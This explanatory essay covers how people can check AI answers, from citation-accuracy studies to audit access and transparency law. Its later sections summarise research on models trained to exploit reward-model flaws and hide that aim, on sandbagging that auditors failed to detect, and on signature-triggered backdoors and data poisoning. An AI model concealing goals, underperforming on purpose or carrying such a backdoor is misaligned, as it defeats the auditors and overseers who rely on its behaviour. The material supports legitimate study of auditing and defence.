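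The combined figure of 11% is an upper limit, according to WashU (2026), the researchers' university. The researchers could not fully collect some of the cited material, such as Reddit threads and YouTube videos, and some pages may have changed before they saw them. But because a summary contained about 13 claims on average, even a modest error rate meant that only 41.9% of the summaries had support for every claim.

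Xu and colleagues also found that Google's summaries cited more credible websites than the ordinary results on the same page. But the quality of the sources was only weakly related to how faithfully the summary reported them, so a patient who sees a respected hospital cited under a sentence can infer little about whether the hospital's page supports it.

Chatbots can do much worse when a user asks for links. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* (2026) describes an experiment by Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal. Every day for a month, he asked seven chatbots for the five most important news events in Québec, with a link to an article about each. Of the 839 links he received, 311 led to an actual article, and only 142 (17% of the total) led to one that matched the chatbot's summary. These results rest on one person's judgement, and regional news in French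 may be harder for chatbots than most subjects.

### Whether anyone opens them

Most people don't seem to check sources. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, people rarely followed the links inside Google's AI summaries. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with a summary and in 15% of searches without one.

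Google called Pew's method flawed and its searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025). Searches that produce a summary differ from those that don't, so Pew's comparison can't show how much of the drop in clicks the summaries caused. But Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment that avoids this problem. It found that the summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

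People describe themselves as more careful. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the sources, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports the same result as 4% of everyone in the survey. About 10% of respondents use chatbots for news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), and 42% of 10% is about 4%.

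*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only 26% of ChatGPT users in a British survey for a publishers' association said they would click at least one media link in an answer. Publishers have an interest in this subject because they lose money when readers don't click.

None of these surveys recorded what chatbot users did, and Pew's data cover Google searches of all kinds, including many that nobody needs to verify. A patient asking about her liver might well check more carefully. If she opens the link and finds the sentence that supports the claim, she knows the chatbot didn't invent or misread the source. She still has to decide whether the source is right, since a chatbot could accurately cite the bixonimania preprint.

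### From an answer back to the training text

Citations don't cover what a model learned in training. Jiacheng Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI built OLMoTrace (2025) to link a model's answers to its training data. It works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training data the institute publishes in full. Within seconds, the tool searches trillions of words of training text for long passages that appear word for word in the model's answer, and shows the user the documents containing the longest and most unusual matches.

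If an OLMo model was trained on the retracted journal article and repeated its description of bixonimania word for word, the tool could lead the patient to that article. She would then know that the description was copied rather than a conclusion drawn from many sources.

Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document may not have caused the model's answer. The tool also misses paraphrases, so it could find no match for a falsehood the model learned from 300 differently worded pages. Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have no such tool because those models' training data is private.

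### Published instructions

Publishing a system prompt lets outsiders criticise its wording and notice changes, which is why xAI put Grok's prompts online after the unauthorized change of May 2025. But publication doesn't prove that the company's servers use the published text, and the patient can't check whether it produced her answer. Thompson's attack exploited the same gap between what people read and what the computer runs. Even an accurate prompt would leave out what the chatbot had stored about the patient, the pages it retrieved and anything that training had put into the weights.

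Outsiders can test part of the connection for open models. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, compared answers from 31 commercial services that claimed to offer Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had released. Answers from 11 services differed by more than chance would explain. The cause could be innocent, since companies often compress a model to save money. But a customer who had read about tests of the original model was using something slightly different. Outsiders can't run this comparison on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because they have no reference copy.

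Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a service announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone, provides a stronger link between the software researchers can inspect and the software that handles users' requests. Apple publishes each version of the servers' software in a public log, and the phone sends a request only to a server whose hardware certifies that it is running a version in the log. The user still has to trust the chip that issues the certificate, and Thompson warned in 1984 that a change hidden at that level would be almost impossible to detect.

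### Auditing a model for a hidden aim

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find out what a model had secretly been trained to do. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated systems that score models' answers during training, such as a supposed preference for recipes with chocolate. They also trained it not to reveal this aim. Four teams that didn't know the aim then had three days to look for it.

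Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, as an ordinary customer can, and it failed. Four teams auditing one model are too few to give a reliable success rate. The audit was also easier in one way than a real one, because the training data included documents describing the flaws, which a tamperer would try to keep from an auditor.

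Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same task to an AI agent that could examine the model's internal state but not the training data. A single investigation found the hidden aim 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. If an audit finds 42% of hidden aims and never raises a false alarm, a clean report is only 1.7 times as likely for a model without a hidden aim as for a model with one (1 ÷ 0.58). At 13%, it is only 1.15 times as likely.

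*AuditBench* (Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator did best with tools that helped it ask the model many varied questions, and tools for examining the model's internal state helped less. This need not contradict the failure of Marks's fourth team, because the hidden behaviours and the investigators were different. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model and how well they had trained the model not to confess.

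In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute asked its auditors to distinguish models trained to do badly on purpose from models that were simply weak. The auditors could not do so reliably.

A patient can't commission audits like these. She depends on the developer letting auditors in and on someone publishing a report about the version she is using. Even a good report won't cover a system prompt that another company adds later.

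### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some alterations would go undetected no matter how many test questions were asked. Their method for making such an alteration uses a digital signature, which is also what protects a C2PA record.

An attacker could alter a model that approves or rejects loans so that it first checks whether some small details of the application, such as the last digits of several figures, form a valid digital signature of the rest. If they do, the model approves the loan. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. Only someone with the attacker's secret key can produce such a signature, because forging one would take more computing power than anyone has. A tester who can only submit applications therefore has practically no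 chance of finding one that the altered model treats differently from the original. The proof of this assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe.

An inspector who could read this model's workings would see the extra step. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to hide a backdoor from such an inspector, but only in some simpler types of model. The attacker hides it in the random numbers that training starts from. If a further assumption about the difficulty of a mathematical problem holds, nobody can distinguish the resulting model from one without a backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data. The researchers did not prove this for large language models trained in the usual way.

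Two years later, Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two other colleagues showed that a user can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function *f* of the input *x*. For any random number *r*:

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

To avoid giving the model *x* itself, the user asks about *x* + *r* and about *r*, where *r* is a random number, then subtracts the second answer from the first. Each input looks random, so it is very unlikely to contain the attacker's signature. She can repeat the process with new random numbers to catch ordinary errors. The method works only for functions with a suitable mathematical structure. A patient's question about whether a drug is safe has no such structure, so nobody can split it into two random questions.

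Researchers have made more practical progress against cruder backdoors. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft describe a scanner for language models. Models with a backdoor tend to memorise the examples that planted it, so the scanner prompts the model to repeat what it has memorised and searches the output for possible triggers. It needs the model's weights, and it offers no guarantee against an attacker who uses cryptography. But the cruder backdoors are probably the more urgent threat, because using 250 web documents to plant one that makes a model produce gibberish, as Souly and colleagues did, is far easier than building Goldwasser's signature check into somebody else's model.

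### Who checks the inspector

A patient who relies on an audit can also be misled by the auditor. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* (2026), a philosophy paper, examines this problem for AI systems that delete misinformation or make it harder to find. To know that such a system is reliable, its developers have to know that the claims it flags are misinformation. But to know that, they have to know that the process that picked the claims was reliable. Without an independent way to check one or the other, they are like Roxanne, who concludes that her fuel gauge is reliable using only its own readings.

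Developers who appeal to expert consensus would still have to choose which consensus to follow, according to the paper. People seldom argue about the scientific claims least likely to be overturned, such as that the Sun is a star. A system could therefore agree with all of these claims and still be unreliable on everything in dispute.

The paper's alternative is to give no checker final authority. Newspapers, podcasts, campaign groups, AI and other intermediaries would compete to explain what experts have found and would attack one another's mistakes.

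The problem is less circular than the paper suggests. Some claims can be settled without the fact-checker, as when journalists compared Surgisphere's figure for Australian deaths with the national count, and a fact-checker that gets such claims wrong is unreliable. The paper's point that developers can test only a small sample of decisions is stronger, because a fact-checker that succeeds on easy cases may still fail on hard ones.

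The paper also acknowledges what it calls the symmetry problem, which is that dishonest intermediaries can copy whatever honest ones do to win trust. It concludes that there is usually no reliable way to tell them apart, so all of them should stay open to challenge. That may be good advice for a society with years to argue, but it is less useful to a patient who has to choose between two confident rivals this week. The paper also argues for competition without measuring its effects. Competition can't replace access, because a hundred newspapers that can only question a chatbot have no more access to it than Marks's fourth team had to its model.

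Who pays inspectors can matter as much as how many there are. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied auditors who measured pollution from factories in Gujarat, India. The factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and had some readings repeated. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

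An honest inspection also doesn't help people who never hear about its findings. The journalist Charles Seife (2015) identified 57 clinical trials in which FDA inspectors had found serious problems, including false data. Only three of the 78 journal articles from these trials mentioned the inspectors' findings.

### Legal duties and voluntary promises

*AI Transparency in European News Media* (Media and Journalism Research Center, 2026) explains a transparency rule in the EU's AI Act that began to apply on 2 August 2026. Publishers must disclose that AI wrote a text published to inform the public on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The same article of the Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and to mark AI-generated pictures, sound, video and text so that software can recognise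 them. Systems that were already on the market have extra time to add the marks. These rules don't require the text to be true or its sources to be sound.

Starting in January 2027, a California law signed in October 2025 bars large online platforms from knowingly stripping provenance records from the files people upload. If platforms comply, more records should survive a test like *The Washington Post*'s.

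Another Californian measure, a bill introduced in 2025 as AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol in a public register before they carry out audits that state law requires. The public could use the register to look up auditors and report misconduct. Enrolment would not show that an auditor is competent, and companies would choose their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

The most extensive access on offer has only been promised. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Embedded evaluators could get the weights and training data that Marks's fourth team lacked. Both commitments are voluntary, so either company could narrow its own later. Their value to the patient will depend on whether the evaluators can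 publish their findings without the company's permission.
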